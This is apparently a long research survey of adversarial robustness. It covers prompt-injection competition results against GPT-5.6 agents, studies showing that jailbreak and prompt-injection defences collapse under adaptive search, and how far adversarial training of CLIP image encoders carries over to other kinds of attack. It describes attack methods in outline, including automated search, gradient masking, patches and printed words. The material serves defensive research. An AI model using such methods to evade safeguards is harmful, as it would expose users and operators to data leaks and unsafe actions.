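Attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, provide a check on OpenAI's results. They come from a competition in early 2026 in which participants tried to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money in 28 new scenarios. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the final set contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many of the targeted models. Anthropic marks only Gemini 3.1 Pro as a target in the competition, so the attacks on GPT-5.6 were apparently transfer attacks.

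Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Training on GPT-Red's attacks seems to have barely helped Sol on this set, even though Sol's family had withstood every human attack from the previous competition. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, and they ranked in the reverse of their order in OpenAI's own tests.

| Version of GPT-5.6 | Success per attempt, OpenAI's indirect tests | Success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks |
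|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two columns count attempts differently, so only the rankings are comparable. The differences in the OpenAI column are small and may be due to chance. Even so, Luna's good result there did not predict that it would fail more than twice as often as Sol on Gray Swan's attacks.

A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate. The successful attacks must therefore be concentrated in certain scenarios, while Sol resists repeated attempts in others. GPT-Red may have missed a few kinds of weakness that people found.

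Anthropic competes with OpenAI and helped build the benchmark. It tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. Extra safeguards would normally lower the success rate against Sol, so they are unlikely to explain the 20%. They could still distort the comparison with GPT-5.5 if the two services had different protections.

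GPT-5.5 is also a demanding baseline because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of the latest round of attack and retraining, and earlier rounds may have helped a good deal. Sol may also have become easier to attack in other ways as it became more capable, which could have cancelled out a gain from the training.

Developers can make models much more resistant to these attacks. The rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and in September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the same benchmark. The scenarios include agents that operate a computer through its screen, but the published rates combine these with coding and other tool use, so they don't measure how well any of the models resists an attack in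 a screenshot.

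## The case that defences trained on known attacks fail against new ones

GPT-5.6 Sol's weaker results against outsiders' attacks would not surprise the security researchers who have spent years breaking published defences. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Milad Nasr of OpenAI are among the best known. They accept that some kinds of training make models more robust, but object to the usual evidence for it, a low success rate for attacks that predate the defence.

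Proponents of this view argue first that a developer has to settle on a defence and release it, and an attacker can then study it and search for an input that beats it. The attacker needs only one such input, whereas the developer has to show that no attack can succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

Let S(D, a) be 1 if attack a beats defence D and 0 if it fails. A test on a static attack set A₀ measures

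average of S(D, a) over all a in A₀,

but an attacker who can choose from a much larger set A gets

max of S(D, a) over all a in A.

A defence that stops 990 of 1,000 collected attacks has an attack success rate of 1%, but someone who finds one of the other ten can use it repeatedly. Training on all 1,000 could lower the rate to 0% without stopping any attack outside the collection. It could also teach the model to defend against attacks more generally, and researchers can tell which happened only by searching for new attacks.

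Testers who run several strong attacks can still overstate a classifier's robustness if they average the results. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half the pictures, but on different halves. The average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each picture reduces it to 0%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy against the best attack for each picture.

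### Gradient masking

PGD finds adversarial images by following the gradient, so a defence can look strong merely because its gradient is useless for the search. The adversarial images still exist, but PGD fails to find them. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it, and the loss rises by 0.01 for each level that one value goes up. The value starts at 117, which rounds to 112. Since 118 and 119 also round to 112, the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the value. At 121, however, the value rounds to 128 and the loss jumps by 0.16. Without the defence, the same change of four levels would have raised the loss by only 0.04. The rounding makes the network more sensitive to this change but prevents PGD from finding it. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient gets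 a slope of 0.01, and PGD then reaches 121 in two steps of 2 levels.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that were described as able to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others altered each picture at random, which made any single gradient unreliable, or passed it through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks that approximated the missing gradients or averaged over the randomness reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, and to 55% for the other.

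Two of the defences did not mask gradients, and both were about as robust as originally reported. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. The other was a variant of adversarial training, and its reported robustness was much lower.

One of the broken defences shows that the protection from adversarial training depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, which removes the gradient. The defence combined this encoding with adversarial training, using an attack adapted to the encoding, and its reported accuracy was 80%. The network had learned to resist only a weak attack, and a better one cut its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training had achieved without the encoding.

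A tester can check for four warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them, a larger attack budget helps the defender, or an attack fails even though the attacker may change the picture without limit. An unlimited attack should always succeed, since the attacker could swap in a different picture.

### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

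Researchers who proposed defences then began to run adaptive attacks on their own work, but this solved only part of the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences whose inventors had all attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that testers have to fit the attack to each defence by hand. Mądry, the researcher most closely associated with adversarial training, co-wrote the paper, so he shares much of the sceptics' outlook.

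The pattern continued with Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that combines a network's internal signals from several noisy, rescaled copies of a picture. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the published code and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Accuracy fell to 11% when they ran PGD for longer, built attacks on a version of the network without the step that masked its gradients, and averaged over the random noise. On the harder CIFAR-100, it fell from 48% to 14%. AutoAttack is a standard tool for testing hardened encoders, so its failure here matters, although ordinary adversarially trained networks have neither the randomness nor the masking step that caused it.

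Zhang's co-authors included Carlini, Tramèr and Hein, whose group developed FARE. They regard adversarial training as the only defence, apart from those with a mathematical guarantee, that has not been broken. They also had to correct a bug in the first version of their own attack, which had allowed changes ten times larger than the permitted budget. It is easy to verify that a defence is broken if the attacker publishes the altered pictures, but the attack also needs to be checked.

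### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, later published at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extended the argument to jailbreaks and prompt injections. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. All the tests used text.

For each defence, the researchers chose whichever of four search methods seemed most promising. The first followed gradients, which works poorly on text, and they used it on only one defence. The second used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third kept a pool of attack texts, had a language model propose variations and used another model to score the results. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

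Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching defend an agent by changing its prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Attack success rates were as low as 1% for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The pool-based search raised them above 95%.

The 1% appears to come from running Spotlighting on a model already retrained for another defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks only from 30% to 28%, so even the static test gave little reason to trust it. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching, both well below 95%.

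Three other defences retrain the model, which makes them more relevant to adversarial training:

| Defence | What it is meant to stop | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% success |
| StruQ | Prompt injections | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injections in agents | 96% success, against a reported 2% on fixed attacks |

All three generate attack examples with set rules and some optimisation, then train on them. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early adversarial training on images, which used weak or precomputed attacks and failed in the same way. They make an exception for training that optimises new attacks against the model as it learns, but only within the space of attacks used in training. SafeMLLM and GPT-Red's self-play both train this way. However, SafeMLLM's near-zero attack success rates come from tests with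 older attacks that nobody redesigned for it, and Nasr and colleagues distrust this kind of test.

Filters did somewhat better. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, but 71% of the time against PIGuard running with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so part of its resistance may come from blocking too much.

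Other groups have since found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences that scored best against static attacks, including MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a jailbreak method that adapts to its target succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 97.9% with the filter Llama Guard 3 and 93.4% with SafeHarbor, a newer defence. Both groups propose their own defences, so they had a reason to show older ones at their weakest, but their results agree with those of researchers who had nothing to promote.

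### Does partial robustness help?

Defenders can reply that an imperfect defence is still useful if it makes attacks harder. The results for MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, give a rough estimate of how much harder. Successful searches needed a median of 14 queries against the original model and 37 against the retrained one, which is about two and a half times as many but still very few. Athalye and colleagues reject slower attacks as evidence of robustness altogether, and Nasr and colleagues say much the same about a defence that a day of computing on a cluster of processors can overcome. That standard suits a claim that a defence is secure, but a company deciding whether to install a cheap filter can reasonably care about how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a limited measure against unsophisticated attackers.

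Real attackers may also get few attempts, because a company can suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests. The searches allowed up to 800 queries and often used information that an outsider would lack, such as a filter's confidence score or the probabilities of a model's tokens. Single attempts by people in the competition usually failed. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, and only 0.4% succeeded against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time to check its actions. MELON therefore helped a great deal against single human attempts, even though the automated search beat it 89% of the time with the same base model.

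The competition results are less reassuring when all the participants are counted as a single attacker. Together they beat every challenge, and they succeeded in all 29 scenarios where they could be compared with the automated search, which succeeded in 69%. Attackers share what works, so the first success matters more than the average attempt. They can also practise on their own accounts before targeting a victim. The reply is strongest for attacks that nobody can rehearse, which are probably rare for a product that anyone can buy.

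In the Cognitive Revolution interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini says that adversarial training on images typically gives 50% to 70% accuracy under attack. That is far better than zero, but at 70% an attacker can expect one success in about four attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. However, accuracy under a white-box attack is the share of pictures on which a long search found no successful attack. Searching the same picture again will often fail too, so the attacker needs four different pictures. This is possible for someone trying to get any one of many banned images past a filter, but not for someone who has to alter a particular medical scan.

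Another answer is that developers who keep attacking and retraining their systems can respond to new attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) accepts that every static defence misses some attack, but proves that repeated repair eventually covers every attack if the set of attacks is finite, each attack gets a repair at some point and no repair is undone. For example, if five attacks get their repairs in rounds 2, 7, 3, 9 and 4, the defence covers all five from round 9 onwards.

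The proof is correct, but its conditions are hard to meet. Retraining a neural network can undo earlier repairs, and the proof sets no limit on the number of rounds. There are far too many possible pictures for developers to repair attacks one at a time, so repair is practical only if each round also stops many attacks that nobody has tried. The sceptics question whether it does. Gemini 2.5's training, for example, did little to stop newly optimised attacks through the calendar tool.

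### What carries over to images

Results on text do not transfer directly to pixel attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made the problem harder. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, a fixed limit on pixel changes and a strong automatic search. A jailbreak has no agreed definition of harm and no limit on the text, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Researchers can therefore test image defences far more thoroughly, and a good result on such a test is stronger evidence that the defence works. However, the paper says that defending against even small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

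Image defences tested only against standard attacks can fail just as badly as prompts do. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) propose a defence for CLIP that needs no training. It flips and rotates the picture, compares the resulting vectors with the original one and, if the differences point the same way, shifts the original vector in that direction. Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, average accuracy over 13 collections was 80.9%, suspiciously higher than the 60.2% on clean pictures. Su and Balogh traced this to the attack, which pushes a picture's vector directly away from the right answer, in a direction the defence can detect and reverse. When they designed an attack around the defence, accuracy on six collections fell from 76.7% to 7.2%. The accuracy of a rival method from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which alters each picture to counteract a possible attack, fell from 16.5%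 to 1.3%.

Neither method trains on attacks, so these failures are evidence of weak testing, not of a flaw in hardened encoders. FARE, ΔCLIP and the AdvXL encoders were trained on attacks that were regenerated as the weights changed, and their white-box tests ran a new search against the finished model. Better searches have still lowered the scores, as the ensemble attack of Malik and colleagues did with FARE, but FARE kept a clear lead over the ordinary encoder. Adversarial training on images therefore has a better record than prompt-based defences, as the defenders claim, but that record covers limited pixel changes. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the protection carries over poorly to other measures of distance.

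Readable instructions in a picture are closer to the text attacks that Nasr and colleagues studied. They have no perturbation budget, and an attacker can reword them endlessly, so there is the same reason to distrust scores from a fixed set of visual prompt injections. The AdaptiveVPI benchmark extends adaptive testing to screenshots.

Pixel attacks are already practical against deployed models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using public CLIP models and long-established methods, then showed them to commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or hide explicit content, success rates on six models ranged from 22% to 100%. These results fit earlier findings that pixel changes transfer well when they make a model misrecognise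 a picture, but unreliably when they are used for jailbreaks or prompt injections. The companies do not disclose whether they harden their image encoders, so the experiment cannot show whether adversarial training would have stopped these attacks.

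## How far trained robustness extends to other kinds of attack

Sceptics and defenders of adversarial training agree that it helps against attacks close to those used in training, but they disagree about how close an attack has to be. The published tests are easiest to compare by their distance from the training attack. The nearest tests run the same attack on new pictures. More distant tests use a larger perturbation budget or a stronger search, a different measure of perturbation size, a different goal, or a visibly different kind of change, such as a patch or a printed word. Attacks on the text are furthest from training on pixels.

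Image encoders trained to resist adversarial examples keep much of their robustness on new images and against attacks with new goals. Their robustness falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, and the training gives little or no protection against attacks that use readable text.

### New pictures

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* adversarially trained CLIP encoders on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, then ran AutoAttack at the same budget on ImageNet and on 16 datasets left out of the training. Robustness carried over to the new datasets about as well as clean accuracy did. Under attack, TeCoA's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 32.8% on ImageNet and from 43.3% to 21.8% on the other datasets, so it kept about half of its clean accuracy in both cases. FARE kept 40% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet and 45% on the other datasets.

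The averages combine very different results. FARE's accuracy under attack was 62.6% on a collection with ten broad categories, such as ship and horse, but only 2.8% on a collection of car models, where its accuracy without an attack was 39.5%. This is probably because similar categories have vectors that lie close together, so a small change in the picture's vector is enough to move it to a wrong category.

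### Larger budgets and stronger searches

In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained encoders at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested them with PGD at budgets up to four times as large. The table gives average accuracy over 15 image datasets.

| Test budget | TeCoA | FARE | Dong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 38.9% | 37.9% | 44.3% |
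| 2/255 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| 3/255 | 14.7% | 13.4% | 16.1% |
| 4/255 | 8.4% | 7.7% | 9.9% |

At 4/255, four times their training budget, the hardened encoders were about as weak as ordinary CLIP at 1/255, where CLIP scored 7.2%. Encoders trained at 4/255 did better at that budget, with 14.8% for TeCoA and 19.0% for the new method. Robustness does not always decline so steeply. Malik and colleagues found that whole-model training still helped at twice its training budget.

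A better search also lowers accuracy more when the perturbation budget is large. When Dong and colleagues trained and tested the new method at 1/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 44.3% to 42.7%. When they trained and tested at 4/255, the same switch lowered it from 19.0% to 14.7%.

### Other measures of size

All these budgets limit the largest change to any one colour value, which mathematicians call the ℓ∞ size of the change. Two other common measures add up the changes across the whole picture. For a change δ with entries δᵢ, the three are

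‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|,  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²),  ‖δ‖₁ = Σᵢ |δᵢ|.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget makes small changes everywhere. With an ℓ1 budget, the attacker can make a few very large ones.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied attackers who can choose between kinds of attack. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ∞ attack that changes each colour value by up to 4 levels, an ℓ1 attack whose changes total up to 2,000 levels, or both. The ℓ1 limit is enough to raise seven colour values from zero to full brightness.

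The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks kept 71.0% accuracy against them, but only 16.4% when the attacker could use the stronger of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on each picture. The network trained only on ℓ1 attacks transferred much better, keeping 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 53.1% when the attacker could choose. Training each time on the stronger of the two attacks raised accuracy against this attacker to 61.1%. If resisting one attack did not make it harder to resist the other, a single network could have reached 66.2%.

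Small rotations and shifts lowered accuracy even more. When the attacker could use them instead of pixel noise, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.7%. Training on both attacks raised it to 65.7%, but combining a smaller rotation with weaker noise lowered it to 56.0%, so a network trained on two attacks can still be vulnerable to a mixture of them.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in one artificial task no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals y, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but the sum of all of them has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

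An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can shift every weak feature and move the mean of their sum from 200 to −200, but can hardly change the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum by at most 2, far less than the roughly 200 needed to cancel it. A classifier that relies on the weak features is therefore vulnerable to the first attacker, and one that relies on the strong feature is vulnerable to the second. The theorem shows that however a classifier combines the features, its error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, which is the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

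Real pictures are less extreme, as the 61.1% on CIFAR-10 shows. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together produced only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because of gradient masking. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, and the networks learned to ignore any value below a threshold that the ℓ∞ attack could not reach. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks could push a pixel past the threshold, but the gradient below it was zero, so the PGD-style attacks used in training missed these changes, while attacks that need no gradients found them. Adversarial training can therefore produce the same flaw that Athalye and colleagues found in other defences.

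AdvXL was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks but reached record accuracy under the other two measures, which suggests that robustness transfers better in newer encoders. Its test budgets differ from those used on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) also reports all three measures for classifiers trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The main tests of FARE, TeCoA and ΔCLIP inside vision-language models use only ℓ∞ attacks.

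### Another goal within the same budget

An attacker can stay within the pixel budget used in training but have a different goal. FARE's training attack uses no text, whereas the usual test attack pushes a picture's vector away from the right sentence and towards wrong ones. FARE still kept 22.4% accuracy under this attack on the 16 unseen datasets in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, slightly more than TeCoA, which had trained on attacks guided by text.

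The same paper measured what each training attack does to a picture. Unattacked ImageNet pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 to their category sentences and 0.313 to detailed captions. TeCoA's attack cut the similarity to the category sentences to 0.120 but left 0.203 for the captions, so the attack left much of the pictures' other content intact. FARE's attack cut the two similarities to 0.170 and 0.157. When the researchers added captions to FARE's attack, the caption similarity fell to 0.091.

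Training on this combined attack gave an average accuracy of 25.8% on the unseen collections, compared with 22.4% for FARE. Using category names instead of captions gave 23.3%. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered the average to 24.3%. Removing nouns lowered it to 23.2% but raised accuracy on a collection of textures from 14.6% to 20.8%. The category names in that collection are mostly adjectives, so the encoder may learn to protect the features that its training text describes.

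The gain disappeared on a larger CLIP encoder, where the caption-guided version averaged 24.7% over 12 collections and FARE averaged 25.5%. This reversal comes from a two-category set of tissue images, on which FARE scored 48.0% with and without an attack, probably because it gave nearly every image the same answer. Without that set, the caption-guided encoder leads 24.3% to 23.5%.

Attackers can also target a broader category, for instance by making a model classify a picture of a wolf as something other than a canine. Dong and colleagues argue that encoders trained on narrow categories do not become robust at this level. Their averages for TeCoA only partly support this claim. AutoAttack lowered TeCoA's accuracy by about 15 percentage points on both kinds of category, from 52.6% to 37.6% on narrow ones and from 61.8% to 47.2% on broad ones.

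They also tested whether pictures attacked at the broad level fool the encoder at the narrow level. These pictures lowered TeCoA's narrow accuracy to 46.6%, a much smaller drop than a direct attack causes.

Their remedy is to attack several category levels at once during training, such as wolf, canine, carnivore and mammal. The method places the categories in hyperbolic space, a curved space that can represent a branching tree with little distortion. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 42.7% on narrow categories and 57.1% on broad ones. A simpler version in ordinary space reached 55.4% on broad categories but only 38.2% on narrow ones, so most of the benefit was at the level where the researchers had added training.

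The finished encoder recognised narrow categories slightly better in pictures attacked at the broad level (63.3%) than in clean ones (62.1%). This result looks wrong because an effective attack should not raise accuracy. The transfer test may therefore provide little evidence about the new method.

Attackers can also have goals unrelated to classification, such as jailbreaking a model. In tests by Malik and colleagues, the web-trained AdvXL encoder resisted jailbreak images better than ordinary CLIP did.

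### Fog, snow and warping

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a set of attacks that developers were meant to keep out of training. Besides an ℓ1 attack, the set includes elastic warping, changes to a picture's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow and patterned noise. The attacker optimises each effect, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Random, unoptimised versions of the new effects do little harm to a classifier.

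For an attack A, they tested accuracy at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆ and computed

UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ).

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy the researchers could reach by training a standard network against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as one trained against that attack. For networks trained on 100 of ImageNet's categories, the table gives this score for ℓ∞ attacks and its mean over the six unforeseen attacks.

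| ℓ∞ budget in training | Clean accuracy | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Score on unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training with a moderate budget tripled the score on unforeseen attacks. Raising the budget beyond 8/255 at first continued to improve robustness to ℓ∞ attacks but reduced it against the others. Lower clean accuracy explains some of this drop but probably not all, because between 4/255 and 32/255 clean accuracy fell by 16% in relative terms and the score on unforeseen attacks fell by 25%. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks had begun to overfit to ℓ∞ changes. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen one of the two largest budgets.

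Training on ℓ2 attacks transferred better, with a score of up to 50.7. Adding ℓ∞ attacks doubled the computation but raised the score only to 50.9. AugMix, an ordinary data augmentation method that mixes simple random edits of each training picture, raised the score of a network trained without attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

Even the best ℓ2 training did not help much against fog. Malik and colleagues also found that simulated fog hurt hardened encoders, though no attacker had optimised it. Both results suggest that training on pixel noise does not prepare a network for a loss of contrast. No comparable set of unforeseen attacks seems to exist for vision-language models.

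### Patches

A patch breaks the assumption behind an ℓ∞ budget, which is that no colour value changes by more than a small amount. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a defence trained at 4/255, the table compares the strongest noise the budget allows with two patches that change every colour value they cover by 128 levels.

| Change | Largest single change (ℓ∞) | ℓ2 size | Total change (ℓ1) |
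|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 4 levels over the whole picture | 4 | 1,552 | 602,112 |
| Patch of 7 by 7 pixels | 128 | 1,552 | 18,816 |
| Patch of 32 by 32 pixels | 128 | 7,094 | 393,216 |

The smaller patch covers a thousandth of the picture and has the same ℓ2 size as the noise. Its total change is 32 times smaller than the noise's, but its largest single change is 32 times the training budget. The patched picture therefore lies far outside the set of pictures that the training was meant to protect, and a low worst-case loss within that set gives no guarantee about how the model responds to the patch.

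Protecting a model against patches requires training it on attacks that limit the area of the change instead of its strength. Raising the budget to 128/255 instead wouldn't work. No colour value is more than 128 levels from middle grey, so an attacker could turn the whole picture grey, and no model could then describe the original scene.

Pixel training might still help somewhat in practice, as it did against snow and warping. But no published test seems to have measured how robust FARE, TeCoA or ΔCLIP is to an optimised patch.

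### Printed words and visible instructions

Direct tests of hardened encoders on typographic attacks are also scarce. The main one is an audit, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026), which compared 22 models, including three ordinary CLIP encoders from OpenAI, four versions of FARE and two of TeCoA. None of the test pictures contained PGD noise.

The typographic pictures came partly from RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, and partly from ImageNet photographs with a false category name printed on them. The audit also used ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 unaltered photographs that people mostly recognise but an older type of network gets wrong. The third group was animal pictures that an image generator made from odd prompts, such as one about green dogs stretching in fog. A search program kept the prompts whose pictures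 a classifier most often got wrong.

The hardened encoders did worse than ordinary CLIP on both RTA-100 and ImageNet-A, correctly classifying 31.6% and 34.2% of the pictures, respectively. Jia and colleagues show ordinary CLIP's scores only in a chart. For a rough comparison, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), which introduced RTA-100, reports an average of 46.8% for ordinary CLIP on three sets of real photographs with misleading words. The two papers may have used different versions of CLIP, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

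The audit's evidence does not quite prove its conclusion that adversarial fine-tuning can make such weaknesses worse. Hardened encoders recognise many ordinary pictures less well than CLIP does, as *Robust CLIP* had already found, so they might score lower on photographs with misleading words even if the words misled them no more than they misled CLIP. RTA-100 has no matching photographs without the words, so the two effects are hard to separate. The audit also pools FARE with TeCoA, although the two methods train towards different targets.

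Maps of which parts of a picture influenced the encoder suggest that the problem remains. The printed word dominated ordinary CLIP's maps. Hardened CLIP's maps were smoother, but the word still had a strong influence. SigLIP2, an encoder from a different family, performed best overall despite having no adversarial training. Jia and colleagues attribute its strength to more varied training data, but they did not test this explanation.

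Researchers mostly build separate defences against typographic attacks, and none of the three described here trains on pixel noise. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* adds a learned token to the category sentence and leaves both encoders unchanged. This raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on synthetic typographic pictures and 17.7 on real ones, but lowered it by 0.6 points on ordinary pictures. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the components of CLIP that respond to written words and suppresses them when the model is in use. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) takes a similar approach.

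For visible instructions, the closest direct test is the one by Lu and colleagues, in which a hardened encoder barely affected FigStep's written requests.

### Attacks on the text

Hardening the image encoder leaves the text encoder as vulnerable as before. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) measured this with BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to replace words with plausible alternatives. In CLIP's category sentences, the attack mostly replaces the category name. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after training on ImageNet, where MMCoA is the paper's own method.

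| Training | No attack | Image attack | Text attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| TeCoA, on attacked images | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| MMCoA, on attacked images and text | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

TeCoA did slightly worse under text attack than ordinary fine-tuning, so training on attacked images did not protect it against text attacks. MMCoA uses two losses, one matching attacked images with clean sentences and the other matching clean images with attacked sentences. It never pairs an attacked image with an attacked sentence, yet it kept 30.0% accuracy when both were under attack. If the two attacks succeeded independently, the expected accuracy would be about 28%, so combining them did no more damage than their separate effects would predict.

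The combined attack was probably not the strongest possible. Against the original CLIP, it did less damage than the image attack alone, which should not happen if the attacker chooses well. The threat is also somewhat artificial in classification, where the developer normally writes the category sentences and an attacker cannot change them. It is more realistic when users type the text, as in image search.

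MMCoA needs a fair amount of training data before its robustness transfers to new image datasets. Trained on one ImageNet image per category, it averaged 4.9% accuracy under the combined attack, compared with 4.6% for the original CLIP. With five images per category, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 24.4%, compared with 17.7% for TeCoA.

Dong and colleagues gained much less from attacking text during training. Accuracy under BERT-Attack was 40.5% when training used only image attacks and 41.8% when it used both image and text attacks. Accuracy under a joint attack on image and text rose from 30.9% to 31.7%. The gain could be small because their training attack slightly shifts the sentence's vectors instead of replacing words, or because they adjust only the last layer of the text encoder. Their results are also averages over 15 datasets, which leave less room for improvement than ImageNet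 because replacing words lowers accuracy more when there are more categories to confuse.

In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2026) also train on both attacked images and attacked text, and report clearly better results than defences that train on only one. They found that pairing each image with a single caption limits the benefit, since many captions can describe it. Extra image-caption pairs helped most when they were varied but the caption still matched the image and the pairs resembled the original data. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) likewise argues that CLIP needs a robust text encoder.

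### Why robustness carries over or stops

Most explanations for the measured accuracies are inferences. The best supported is that training protects a region around each picture, whatever the attacker's goal. If no change within 4/255 can move a picture's vector far, an attacker limited to that budget can achieve little with any search method or goal. This explanation fits the good results against new goals and the steady decline in accuracy at larger budgets. It also predicts no particular protection against patches or printed words, which lie outside the region.

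Tramèr and Boneh offer a reason why protection outside the region can even get worse. Noise spread over the whole picture can overwhelm many weak cues, so training against it should favour a few strong ones, which an attacker can destroy with a few large changes. They proved this only for their artificial task. It is reasonable to guess that real encoders behave the same way, and the poor transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 supports this.

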